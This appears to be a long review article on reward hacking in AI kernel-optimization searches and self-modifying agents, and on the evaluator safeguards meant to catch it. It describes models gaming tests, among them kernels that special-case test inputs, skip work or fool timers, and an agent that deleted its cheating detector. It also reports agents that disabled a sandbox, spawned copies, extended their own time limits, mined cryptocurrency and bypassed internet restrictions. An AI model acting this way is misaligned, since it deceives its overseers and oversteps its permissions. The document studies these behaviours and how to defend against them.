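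Access to the evaluator may matter more. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that includes the kernel task. METR suspects this is because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

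More recent evidence also points to some deliberate exploitation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes many cases from that year that look premeditated. It cites Thaman, who found that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. Thaman thinks models often present an exploit as a legitimate solution, so an explicit rationale shows that a model reasoned its way to the exploit, but not that it considered the exploit cheating.

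In a kernel search, whether the model intends to exploit the evaluator mainly affects how often exploits occur. A model that can read the evaluator's code and reason about its weaknesses will propose exploits more often than one that finds them by accident. The search selects deliberate and accidental exploits equally, so instructing or training the model to be honest can reduce the number of false speedups but not eliminate them.

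### What remained after the corrections

Sakana's newer system did make some kernels faster. Lange and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, robust-kbench, which has twelve tasks taken from common neural networks. The benchmark runs each kernel on several sets of inputs and starting values and allows an error of only 0.00001, a thousandth of KernelBench's tolerance. The system reached speedups of up to 2.5× on forward passes, in which a network computes its output. Gains on backward passes, which training also requires, were smaller. Optimizing a kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs.

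The 2.5× speedup is the best result, measured against standard PyTorch without its compiler. The search timed each kernel on only one input size. When the team tried other sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while the kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept it.

With the timing flaw fixed, CUDA-L1's average speedup fell from 18× to 3.12×, with a median of 1.42×. Li and colleagues also tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five. Their average still covers all 250 tasks, including those Sakana's team excluded. Counting just the diagonal-matrix task as 1× instead of 64× would lower the average to 2.87×, so the median is a better guide to the speedup on a typical task.

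Makora used a version of KernelBench without the degenerate tasks and took PyTorch's compiler as the baseline. On the first attempt, the retrained GPT-5 wrote correct kernels for 77% of the tasks, but they averaged 0.81× the compiler's speed. Tehrani and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 2.12× for MakoraGenerate, the company's full evolutionary system, which beat the compiler on 72.9% of the tasks. Makora sells kernel optimization and measured this itself, so the figure needs independent confirmation. The 2.12× speedup is slightly above the top of the range Ha gave after withdrawing the claim of 10 to 100×.

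## How can a real speedup be told from a false one?

A quick test is to calculate the fastest the hardware could do the work. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, whose researchers designed KernelBench, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The result has 4,096² entries, and each takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. The chip's peak rate is about 990 trillion operations per second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds, but the chip can do this during the arithmetic. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, either it skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong.

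Good kernels normally take longer than this limit, because the calculation assumes that the arithmetic units never wait and that launching the kernel takes no time. The lab recommends looking more closely even at kernels that only come near the limit.

The limit also depends on what the kernel has to compute and how precisely. An H100 multiplies 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, so a check against the 32-bit limit could flag a valid kernel that works in 16 bits. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the 16-bit limit and flags kernels that beat it by more than 10%. In principle, a valid kernel could also beat the limit by using a method that needs fewer multiplications, like the one AlphaEvolve found for 4 × 4 matrices.

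This test catches only extreme cases. If PyTorch took one millisecond for the multiplication above, a false speedup of 7× would still be within the limit. To catch smaller false speedups, an evaluator needs sound tasks, varied inputs and a fair baseline.

### Repairing KernelBench

KernelBench's 250 tasks come in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. METR filtered out 43 of them, partly for flaws that Sakana's team also screened for later, such as outputs close to zero. METR also removed a few tasks with recurrent networks, which process data step by step, because these carried information from one call to the next.

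The Stanford lab repaired flawed tasks and replaced only those it considered beyond repair. It rearranged sequences whose steps canceled out and made the recurrent networks take their stored information as an explicit input. It also enlarged the data so that single operations and short sequences take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, now takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013, so the kernel's launch time hardly matters.

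*Kevin* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran the reference program immediately before the candidate, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass by reusing correct results the reference had left in memory. The team that trained Kevin-32B fixed this by running the candidate first.

### KernelBench-Verified

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined two other weaknesses, the baseline and the values of the test inputs. They tested seven language models on KernelBench, leaving out three tasks whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had recognized this in all three and achieved apparent speedups of 34× to 235×.

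The baseline was slow because it did not use the Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply matrices. In a mode called TF32, these units round 32-bit numbers to 19 bits and can multiply matrices up to eight times as fast. One line of PyTorch code turns the mode on, but KernelBench's original baseline leaves it off. A generated program could therefore appear much faster than PyTorch just by turning on TF32. Zhang and colleagues turned it on in the baseline.

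The original test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and counted it as incorrect if it failed any of the four tests. Each model had five independent attempts per task, and only its fastest correct kernel counted.

| Model | Tasks solved correctly | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks solved faster than PyTorch |
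|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88× | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80× | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61× | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60× | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57× | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48× | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47× | 40.9% |

GPT-5.5's kernels averaged a 1.43× speedup under the original evaluation. With both changes, every model's kernels, including GPT-5.5's, were slower than PyTorch on average. A programmer would still gain by using GPT-5.5's kernels only where they are faster than PyTorch's.

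The new baseline mattered most for sequences of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication. It cut GPT-5.5's average speedup on these sequences from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the additional inputs reduced it only slightly more, to 0.85×. For single operations, the additional inputs lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. On 53 tasks, the new baseline at least halved the speedup of at least one model. On 29 others, the additional inputs exposed at least one wrong kernel, and six tasks had both problems.

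One of those wrong kernels had the highest speedup in the benchmark, 374×. GPT-5.5 wrote it for ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The program returns the input untouched if it has exactly the size used in the test, and runs a proper kernel for any other size. Multiplying the test inputs by −1 exposes the error, but changing only their size would not have.

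Checking the memory bandwidth limit would also have exposed the false speedup. The input holds 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, so reading it and writing the result moves almost 13 billion bytes. The H200 used in the test moves at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it would need at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a kernel that did all the work to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have had to take a full second.

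### How far to trust the corrected figures

GPT-5.5 did better with BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. Its average speedup on the sequences of operations was 1.63×, although it solved fewer of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to fusion, which combines several steps into one kernel that reads and writes memory less often. Multiplication takes half as long in BF16 as in TF32, so the time saved on memory access is a larger share of the total.

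Their main example doesn't fit this explanation well. The task is a matrix multiplication followed by four simple steps, and GPT-5.5's program reached 1.70× in BF16 but only 0.21× with 32-bit numbers. The team estimates that PyTorch needs 0.95 milliseconds for the 32-bit version, with 0.8 for the multiplication and 0.15 for the other steps. A program at 0.21× would need about 4.5 milliseconds, which is hard to explain by bad fusion of those short steps. It seems more likely that the generated program did its multiplication without TF32. If so, part of the drop to 0.88× reflects a missing setting that a user could easily add. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalizes programs that leave the multiplication to NVIDIA's library, and consider this intentional.

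The baseline also favors the generated kernels because it runs PyTorch without its compiler. GPT-5.5's kernel for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, reached an 8.5× speedup and passed all four input tests. PyTorch's version launches seven kernels that each read from and write to memory, while GPT-5.5's version does everything in one pass. The speedup is real, but PyTorch's compiler fuses steps like these automatically, so a user who already runs the compiler would probably gain much less.

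When Zhang and colleagues lowered the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single operations that GPT-5.5 solved correctly fell from 99% to 83%, yet its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average counts only correct kernels, and the stricter limit mainly excluded slow ones that add up many numbers and so accumulate rounding errors. An average speedup is therefore hard to interpret without the share of tasks solved.

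A kernel can also gain speed by using more memory. GPT-5.5's kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch in 28% of cases. A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory may be unusable in a large model.

### Reading the code of the survivors

Zhang and colleagues then had two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of 453 kernels from five of the models. All 453 had passed the four input tests and beaten the new baseline. Both LLMs flagged the same six kernels as hacks, and the team confirmed four of them, or 0.9% of the 453. The other two only assumed particular data sizes, which the team considers normal practice in kernel programming.

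But more than four kernels were wrong. Claude alone flagged another eight, which the team says contain incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the permitted error. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for how they handle special values such as "not a number".

One of the confirmed hacks pairs about a billion predictions with the wrong targets. The task's only output is an average, and with random data that average is almost the same as it would be with the correct targets. Stricter timing would not catch this, and none of the four input tests did.

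Another case is harder to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel to compute the running product of 32,768 numbers in each row of a table. The kernel stops as soon as the product reaches zero and leaves zeros in the remaining places, which is correct as long as all the inputs are finite. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product takes at most about 150 steps to become too small for the computer to represent, so the kernel skips more than 99% of each row. Its 4.3× speedup is real on the test data but would probably vanish on data whose products stay away from zero. A correctness check can't detect whether the test data are representative.

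### Checking a longer search

Zhang and colleagues tested single answers, written without feedback from a compiler or timer. Their averages therefore don't show how fast a kernel from an evolutionary search would be. Newer work suggests that searches can do considerably better. *JustGoal* (2026) cites AVO, an evolutionary search from NVIDIA in which autonomous agents write the new versions. AVO's attention kernels beat expert ones in some tested configurations.

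Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA gave language models 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks, with feedback from compiling, testing and profiling. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.04× the speed of PyTorch, and 2.85× when it could write kernels in a compact language designed for them. The tasks specify 32-bit inputs but the kernels could calculate in 16 bits, so lower precision may account for part of the gain.

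These averages leave out every attempt that failed an integrity filter, which has three parts:

- A speed check flags kernels that beat the hardware limit by more than 10%.
- An LLM reads the kernel alongside the reference program and a description of the work the task requires, including the number of operations and bytes.
- A program examines the record of what ran on the GPU and flags attempts that used only standard library kernels.

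Without the filter, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high. An apparent 3.8× speedup could then really be only 2×, an error large enough to reverse a comparison between two systems.

The filter corrected the results only after the searches had ended. Hari and colleagues noticed that once an attempt contained an exploit, later attempts tended to inherit it, so some of the 40 attempts probably went into refining programs that the filter later threw out. Running the filter during the search would avoid this, but each rejection would also give the model information about what the filter misses. Zhang and colleagues warn that hidden tests have the same problem if a model learns which ones it failed.

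The hardware limit can also show when to stop searching, since more attempts can gain little once a kernel is close to it. Hari and colleagues replayed their logs and found that stopping early on tasks that were near the limit or had stopped improving would have saved 19 to 43% of the tokens while preserving at least 95% of the average speedup.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores kernels by how close they come to the hardware limit. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports rejecting 14.5% of its own agents' submissions as reward hacks. One kernel exploited a GPU feature that records operations and replays them for timing. It did its work while the evaluator was making the recording but left the recording empty, so the timed replays did nothing. The output was still correct because the first pass had already produced it.

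*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speedups above 1,000× from kernels that could return stored answers after the first run. The team then added rules against such tricks to every agent's prompt. METR's experiments with o3 suggest that instructions alone are a weak defense. Making the trick useless is safer, for example by giving the kernel new inputs on each run and checking each output. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for neural processing units, another kind of accelerator, can optionally refresh the inputs. It also runs each candidate in a separate process and has the evaluator control the timing.

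Even kernels that don't cheat need careful timing. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses the median of repeated runs, because running times in long searches vary more than KernelBench's designers had assumed. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) measures the baseline once and keeps that value, so that a candidate can't slow the baseline down by competing for the GPU. But a fixed value becomes misleading if the GPU later runs at a different clock speed. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) instead times the kernels it compares back to back on an idle GPU, and clears the GPU's cache before each measurement. Four separate batches of these measurements agreed to within 0.3%.

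### From a faster kernel to a faster program

A kernel can pass all of these checks and still not make the program that uses it faster. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tests for this on 43 kernel tasks. An agent had 100 steps to speed up a kernel in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into the training code of complete models, which the agent had not seen, and measured how much data the training processed per second. They counted a run as reward hacking if the kernel had become faster in isolation but the training had not, or if the training failed.

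| Model | Runs counted as reward hacking | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 |

The gap is the fractional increase in the kernel's speed minus the fractional increase in training speed. If a kernel became twice as fast but training speed didn't change, the gap would be 1. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate but the largest gap.

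As searches lengthened from 10 to 100 steps, the gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. Early steps seem to find most of the improvements that carry over to training, while later steps mostly raise the kernel's score in isolation.

The study's definition of reward hacking is too broad. Suppose a kernel takes 2% of training time and an agent honestly makes it 1.25 times as fast. Training time falls by 0.4%, which measurement noise can easily hide, and the study would then count the run as a hack. The study mentions real exploits, such as kernels that disable the calculations needed for training or work only for a few data sizes, but the hacking rates it reports don't separate these from small honest gains. Those rates are good evidence that speedups measured on a kernel alone often fail to carry over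 to training as a whole, but much weaker evidence that most agents cheat.

The researchers also tried having the model review its own search for signs of reward hacking. They added the model's criticism to later prompts but left the tests and scores unchanged. For comparison, they ran the same experiment on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of algorithm-design tasks. There, they counted a gain on the public tests as a hack if it did not appear on the full set.

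| When the model reviewed the search | Kernel tasks | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, with a 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, with a 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, with a 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after 15% of steps helped but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason. With three runs per setting, chance may explain much of the pattern. Reviewing after each new best score gave the best result on kernels but the worst on ALE-Bench, so self-criticism does not replace a better test.

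Reward hacking can fall as agents improve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own supporting code. Over successive versions, the hacking rate fell on 38 combinations of kernel and training setup, even though the score used to select agents did not include kernel tasks. The experiment does not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

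### Why AlphaEvolve's gains held up

Google's results in Borg and Gemini's training held up, while many kernel results did not. The two sets of results differed mainly in what the search could change and what happened after it ended.

| | AlphaEvolve's infrastructure projects | Typical kernel agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the search edits | A ranking formula, a rule for tile sizes, a circuit or compiled attention code | A whole kernel, and often the program that calls it |
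| Can an edit corrupt the answer? | Not in the formula or the tile-size rule | Yes |
| Held-out tests | Recent workloads for the formula, half of the matrix shapes for the tile sizes | Often none |
| Expert review | Chip designers for the circuit, kernel experts for the attention code | Rare, sometimes an LLM instead |
| Measurement in real use | Across Google's fleet for the formula | Rare |

A narrow task rules out most exploits before any test runs. The search for a tile-size rule could not edit the kernel, so it could not return a stored answer or skip part of the matrix. The rule is also short enough for an engineer to notice code that does anything but choose tile sizes. A kernel agent writes the code that produces the answer, so its evaluator must check correctness as well as running time.

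Correctness by construction does not guarantee that a change is useful, which is why the measurements after the ranking formula's rollout matter.

The protection was uneven, though. The automatic tests of the attention code used only random inputs, much as KernelBench does, so confidence in that result depends on the experts' review. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), engineers likewise defined the goal, the tests and the rules for accepting a kernel, and left the agents to search within them. Kernel agents therefore do work under human control, but their output is harder to evaluate.

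AlphaEvolve can exploit weak evaluators too. In the early cache experiment that CHIA describes, it exploited a flaw in the processor simulator. Google's infrastructure projects therefore probably succeeded more because of their safeguards than because AlphaEvolve is less prone to exploiting such flaws.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems. They conclude that the choice of verifier, the program that scores each proposed solution, strongly affects the quality of the results. They consider a clever verifier that steers the search away from unwanted behavior key to finding new results.

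Even a problem with an exact definition can have a weak verifier. Suppose the task is to place points so that many distances between them are equal, and the verifier allows for rounding by treating distances as equal if they differ by less than a millionth. A search could put all the points within a millionth of each other and get a perfect score without solving the problem. Calculating the distances exactly and requiring distinct points would prevent this. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which reports on three further problems attempted with AlphaEvolve, makes mathematicians responsible for designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". They must also prove any general claim that the search's examples suggest. No such proof exists for a kernel's speed, so engineers have to keep measuring it.

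Selective publication limits what anyone can conclude from Google's record. Google has described four infrastructure projects in detail but has not said how many it tried. If it tried 40, the published gains would be just as real, but another company should expect success in about one project out of ten. KernelBench averages include the tasks a model did badly on, so comparing them with Google's chosen successes makes AlphaEvolve look more reliable than the evidence shows.

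Selective publication can also exaggerate gains, since a company is more likely to publish a result that measurement noise inflated. A few failures are public, such as Magellan's first attempts to make compiled programs faster.

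## What happens when a search can change its own procedure, evaluator or limits?

In AlphaEvolve's infrastructure projects, the search could edit only the code that engineers had marked. Other systems can also edit parts of themselves. *EvoDuet* (2026) sorts recent systems by whether they optimize programs, search procedures, prompts or the language model's parameters. A few systems also rewrite their evaluator or the code that runs them, and some agents have changed limits without being asked.

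When a search can change parts of itself, the effect depends on which parts stay fixed. If it only rewords its prompts, every candidate still has to pass the same tests, but if it changes the tests, it can raise its score without producing better programs. The effect also depends on whether the designers permitted the change, whether it took effect during the search, and who could see it.

### Prompts

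AlphaEvolve can rewrite part of its own prompts, an option Novikov and colleagues call meta-prompt evolution. In an extra step, the LLM suggests instructions and background for later prompts. AlphaEvolve keeps these suggestions in a separate database and evolves them much as it evolves programs. A natural way to score a suggestion is by how well the resulting programs score. If kernels written with the advice "choose tiles that divide the matrix evenly" keep scoring well, the search should give that advice more often.

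Removing evolved prompts worsened AlphaEvolve's results on tensor decomposition but hardly changed KernelFoundry's results. The AlphaEvolve team plotted the drop without reporting a number. The two systems and their tasks differ in too many ways to identify why the results disagree, so the benefit of evolving prompts for kernels is uncertain.

Users choose whether to let the search change its own prompt instructions, and a new instruction can affect the same run as soon as a prompt includes it. Instructions are ordinary text, so anyone with access to the database can read them. The risk is small as long as the evaluator is sound. If the evaluator has a flaw, an instruction that steers the model toward the flaw will also look like good advice, and the search may then apply it to candidates that don't descend from the original exploit.

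### Strategy

AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve choose parent programs by fixed rules. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM choose which idea to try next and revise its plan as results come in. The LLM keeps a tree of ideas for speeding up a kernel, each with a priority between 0 and 1. K-Search takes the idea with the highest priority and has the LLM write kernels for it until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement. The LLM then uses the results to add ideas, adjust priorities and delete ideas that look hopeless. The LLM's parameters don't change, and it learns only from the record of past attempts in its prompt.

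The repeated attempts make a search less likely to abandon a good idea because of a coding mistake. If each attempt at an idea has a 20% chance of producing a working kernel, a search that tries the idea once will lose it 80% of the time, while a search that makes seven independent attempts will lose it only 21% of the time.

In one run, K-Search wrote a kernel for the form of attention that DeepSeek-V3 uses when it generates text. The LLM gave top priority to processing several attention heads together, which it predicted would cut memory traffic by a factor of 16. After this worked, the LLM lowered the priority of processing the heads separately and later deleted that idea. It also deleted the idea of dividing a long text among several groups of threads, then restored it as a refinement of the best design so far. The run produced its best kernel in round 102 of 120.

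Cao and colleagues compared K-Search with two evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on four kernels. All three used the same language model and 120 tests per run. A score of 100 means a kernel matches the speed of FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels for serving language models. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

| Kernel | K-Search | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
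| Grouped-query attention, writing | 76.0 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| Latent attention, writing | 47.1 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Latent attention, reading the prompt | 57.4 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Mixture of experts (sends each token to a few of many subnetworks) | 44.1 | 3.1 | 27.9 |
| Average | 56.1 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

K-Search's average is 2.10 times OpenEvolve's, and its largest gain, 14.3×, is on the mixture-of-experts kernel. That gain mainly reflects OpenEvolve's poor result, since K-Search beat ShinkaEvolve by only 1.58× on the same kernel. Without this kernel, K-Search's average lead over OpenEvolve would be about 1.7×. None of the three systems matched the human experts. K-Search's kernels averaged a little over half the speed of those in the FlashInfer library, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated kernels rarely beat FlashInfer's.

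The comparison also doesn't show that revising the strategy caused the gain. Unlike OpenEvolve, K-Search has an explicit plan and retries each idea, and either difference could help even if the plan never changed. The systems had the same number of tests, but K-Search makes extra LLM calls to update its tree, so they may not have used the same number of tokens.

Cao and colleagues designed their system to change its search strategy during a run, and each change affects the system's next choice. The researchers can follow these changes because the LLM writes its ideas in plain language. The evaluator, the number of tests and the rule for abandoning an idea stay fixed, so a bad strategy wastes tests but cannot make a slow kernel score well.

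Some searches also train the language model while they run, and a change to a model's parameters is much harder to inspect than a written plan. TTT-Discover, one such search, made 25,600 attempts at TriMul, a kernel used in predicting protein structures, and reduced its runtime to 1,161 microseconds. K-Search used 300 attempts and reached 1,030 microseconds, 4% less than the 1,074 of the leading entry in a public competition. Neither comparison is exact, because K-Search had stronger language models and its team timed the kernel on its own GPUs after the competition had closed.

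### Evaluator

A search could also test many more candidates if it built itself a faster test. *DuoDiscover* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for something to optimize and a fast proxy measure for it at the same time. According to *Arbor* (2026), DuoDiscover scores candidates 22 times faster than the true evaluation on benchmarks built from code repositories. At that rate, a search could run 2,200 proxy tests in the time it takes to run 100 full tests, though it would still need some full tests to check the best-scoring candidates.

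Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) extend DuoDiscover to processor design in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* and explain how they tie the proxy to the real measure. In their system, DuoArchitect, agents powered by Claude Opus 5.5 design prefetchers for a processor's caches and write their own quick tests, called yardsticks. These tests run on traces, or recordings of real programs.

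| Test | Who controls it | Time per design | Designs tested in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | The agent | 1 second to 34 minutes | about 19,800 |
| Search set: 131 single-core traces and 14 or 15 four-core mixes | The researchers | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Official set: 610 traces and 483 mixes | The researchers | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

An agent can use its own test only to decide which designs to submit. The system freezes a copy of each submitted design, so later edits can't affect it, and compiles the copy with a clean version of the processor simulator. It rejects code that reads the simulator's private data or exceeds the storage limits, then scores the rest on the search set. Only this score determines which designs survive. The system also reruns the agent's test on the frozen copy and records whether it ranks designs in the same order as the search-set score. The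 agents that run the search can't see the official scores.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calibrated the search set on eight published prefetchers, which form 28 pairs. Simulating a shorter stretch of each program gave a τ of 0.857, with 26 pairs in the same order and two reversed. Using fewer programs instead lowered τ to 0.50, with seven pairs reversed, and changed which prefetcher ranked first.

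The agents found the same tradeoff when they shortened their evaluations. Kon and colleagues compared how these evaluations and the search set ranked designs, counting only pairs of designs that differed by at least 0.1%.

| Traces in the yardstick | Speed relative to the search set | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (the template supplied to agents) | 3× | 86% |
| 16–20 | 26× | 77% |
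| 7–15 | 65× | 57% |
| 6 or fewer | 59× | 50% |

The shortest evaluators did no better than chance. If the system had selected survivors by those scores, it would have built each generation on designs chosen almost at random. Even the working evaluators made mistakes. Nine of the 69 improvements they predicted did not appear on the search set. The system resets agents to the 56-trace template after each 24-hour step, so a bad evaluator cannot persist for the whole run.

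A proxy can also be consistently wrong in one direction, which is worse than noise. The template yardstick tests only single-core programs, so a search that relied on it could accept designs that let one core slow down the others on a four-core processor. Each agent can also modify its own copy of the simulator. One agent made page walks, the lookups that find where data is stored in memory, take no time, and performance on Google's traces rose by 7 to 19%. It did this to measure how much a perfect solution would gain, then wrote a real mechanism that gained 1.24% on the search set. If the system had accepted the score from the modified simulator, the prefetcher would have appeared up to 19% better without any change to its code.

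This arrangement protects the search much better against false gains than against missed ones. About 18,000 designs never reached the search set, and the agreement records cover only designs that agents submitted, so nobody would know if the yardsticks wrongly rejected a very good design.

In simulation, the final prefetcher raised performance by 9.2% over the standard design, compared with 3.5% for the winning human entry in a prefetching competition. Most of the gain carried over to new workloads. On the small-cache processor that the search had designed it for, the prefetcher gained 14.0% on the 14 four-core workload mixes used in the search and 12.0% on the 469 others.

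Kon and colleagues let the agents change the tests at any time, and the changes took effect during the run. Rerunning the tests still gave the researchers a record of how accurate each one had been. Their figures are for DuoArchitect, and DuoDiscover's own proxies may be more or less accurate.

A kernel's running time in isolation is also a proxy, because a fast kernel can still slow down the full service by using up a shared resource. *Arbor*, which optimizes the software that serves and trains models on AMD GPUs, therefore runs an end-to-end test before it accepts a change.

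*DUET* (2026) takes the riskier approach of optimizing both the agent that solves the tasks and the grader that directly provides the score. It argues that such a grader can judge qualities that executable tests miss. But the score can rise either because the solver improves or because the grader becomes more lenient. Telling these causes apart requires a measure that neither the solver nor the grader can change, such as DuoArchitect's search set.

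### Agent code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that rewrote its own search code. The researchers started with an improver, a short program that prompts an LLM for better versions of another program and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for other tasks.

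With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds and adopted known search methods such as genetic algorithms. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem not used during self-improvement, the improved version's programs scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original's. With the weaker GPT-3.5, self-improvement made the improver worse. Self-improvement changed how the improver used the language model, but not the model itself.

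Zelikman and colleagues also found reward hacking. One program received an accuracy score of more than 1,000% because it returned its predictions in a shape that the scoring code handled incorrectly. In under 1% of cases, GPT-4 wrote an improver that turned off a setting meant to confine generated code to a sandbox, or isolated environment. The experiment permitted rewriting the improver, with each new version taking over in the next round, but not turning off the sandbox. The researchers found these cases by examining the generated code.

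*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead.

The search starts with one agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the search picks an agent from an archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

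The initial agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems to fix in real software, and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models stayed fixed, so all of the improvement came from better tools and ways of working, such as more precise file editing. These figures do not show that the search became faster, because they measure tasks solved, not the time or cost of a run.

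Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. To test this, they had the original agent make every modification, and the search did worse. This supports their assumption, but the benchmark is only a rough measure of an agent's skill at self-modification. In the Polyglot experiment, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite themselves but OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises, so the score partly reflected a model that took no part in the rewriting.

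The reported reward hacking occurred in a separate experiment, in which agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a test program, when they had not. The researchers used the search to try to fix this, detecting false claims with markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to tamper with the detection. The system let agents edit their own code, which included part of what the evaluator depended on. The change took effect immediately, and the researchers discovered it by reading the code and the records of how it had evolved.

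The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it maintains the archive or selects parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two further variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, which addresses the weakness of judging an agent only by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, which leaves less time to review a change before it takes effect.

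### Limits

Sakana's AI Scientist proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Lu, Lu and colleagues describe two incidents in which the system changed code in ways that affected its own limits. In one, it added a command to its experiment code that launched another copy of the system, which could launch more copies, and the number of running processes grew until a person stopped them. In the other, some experiments exceeded the time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

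The system was allowed to write experiment code but not to give itself more time or processes. The restart took effect during the run. The paper also describes an attempt to extend the time limit, but doesn't establish that the system gained any extra time. The designers could see both changes in the code. They had isolated the system only lightly, and they recommended stricter isolation with limits on storage and internet access.

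A time limit is part of the evaluation. If an experiment takes four hours and the limit is two, the search can pass by halving the running time or by doubling the limit. Only the first makes the code faster, but both get the same score if it records only whether the experiment finished.

Reports from around the start of 2026 onward describe agents that went further and used computing resources or outside systems without permission:

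- In *Let It Flow*, a technical report, a team at Alibaba describes an agent in training that used some of its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which came to light through firewall alerts.
- METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a July security test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers.
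- Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the breaches occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April.
- According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent had contacted an outside chatbot.

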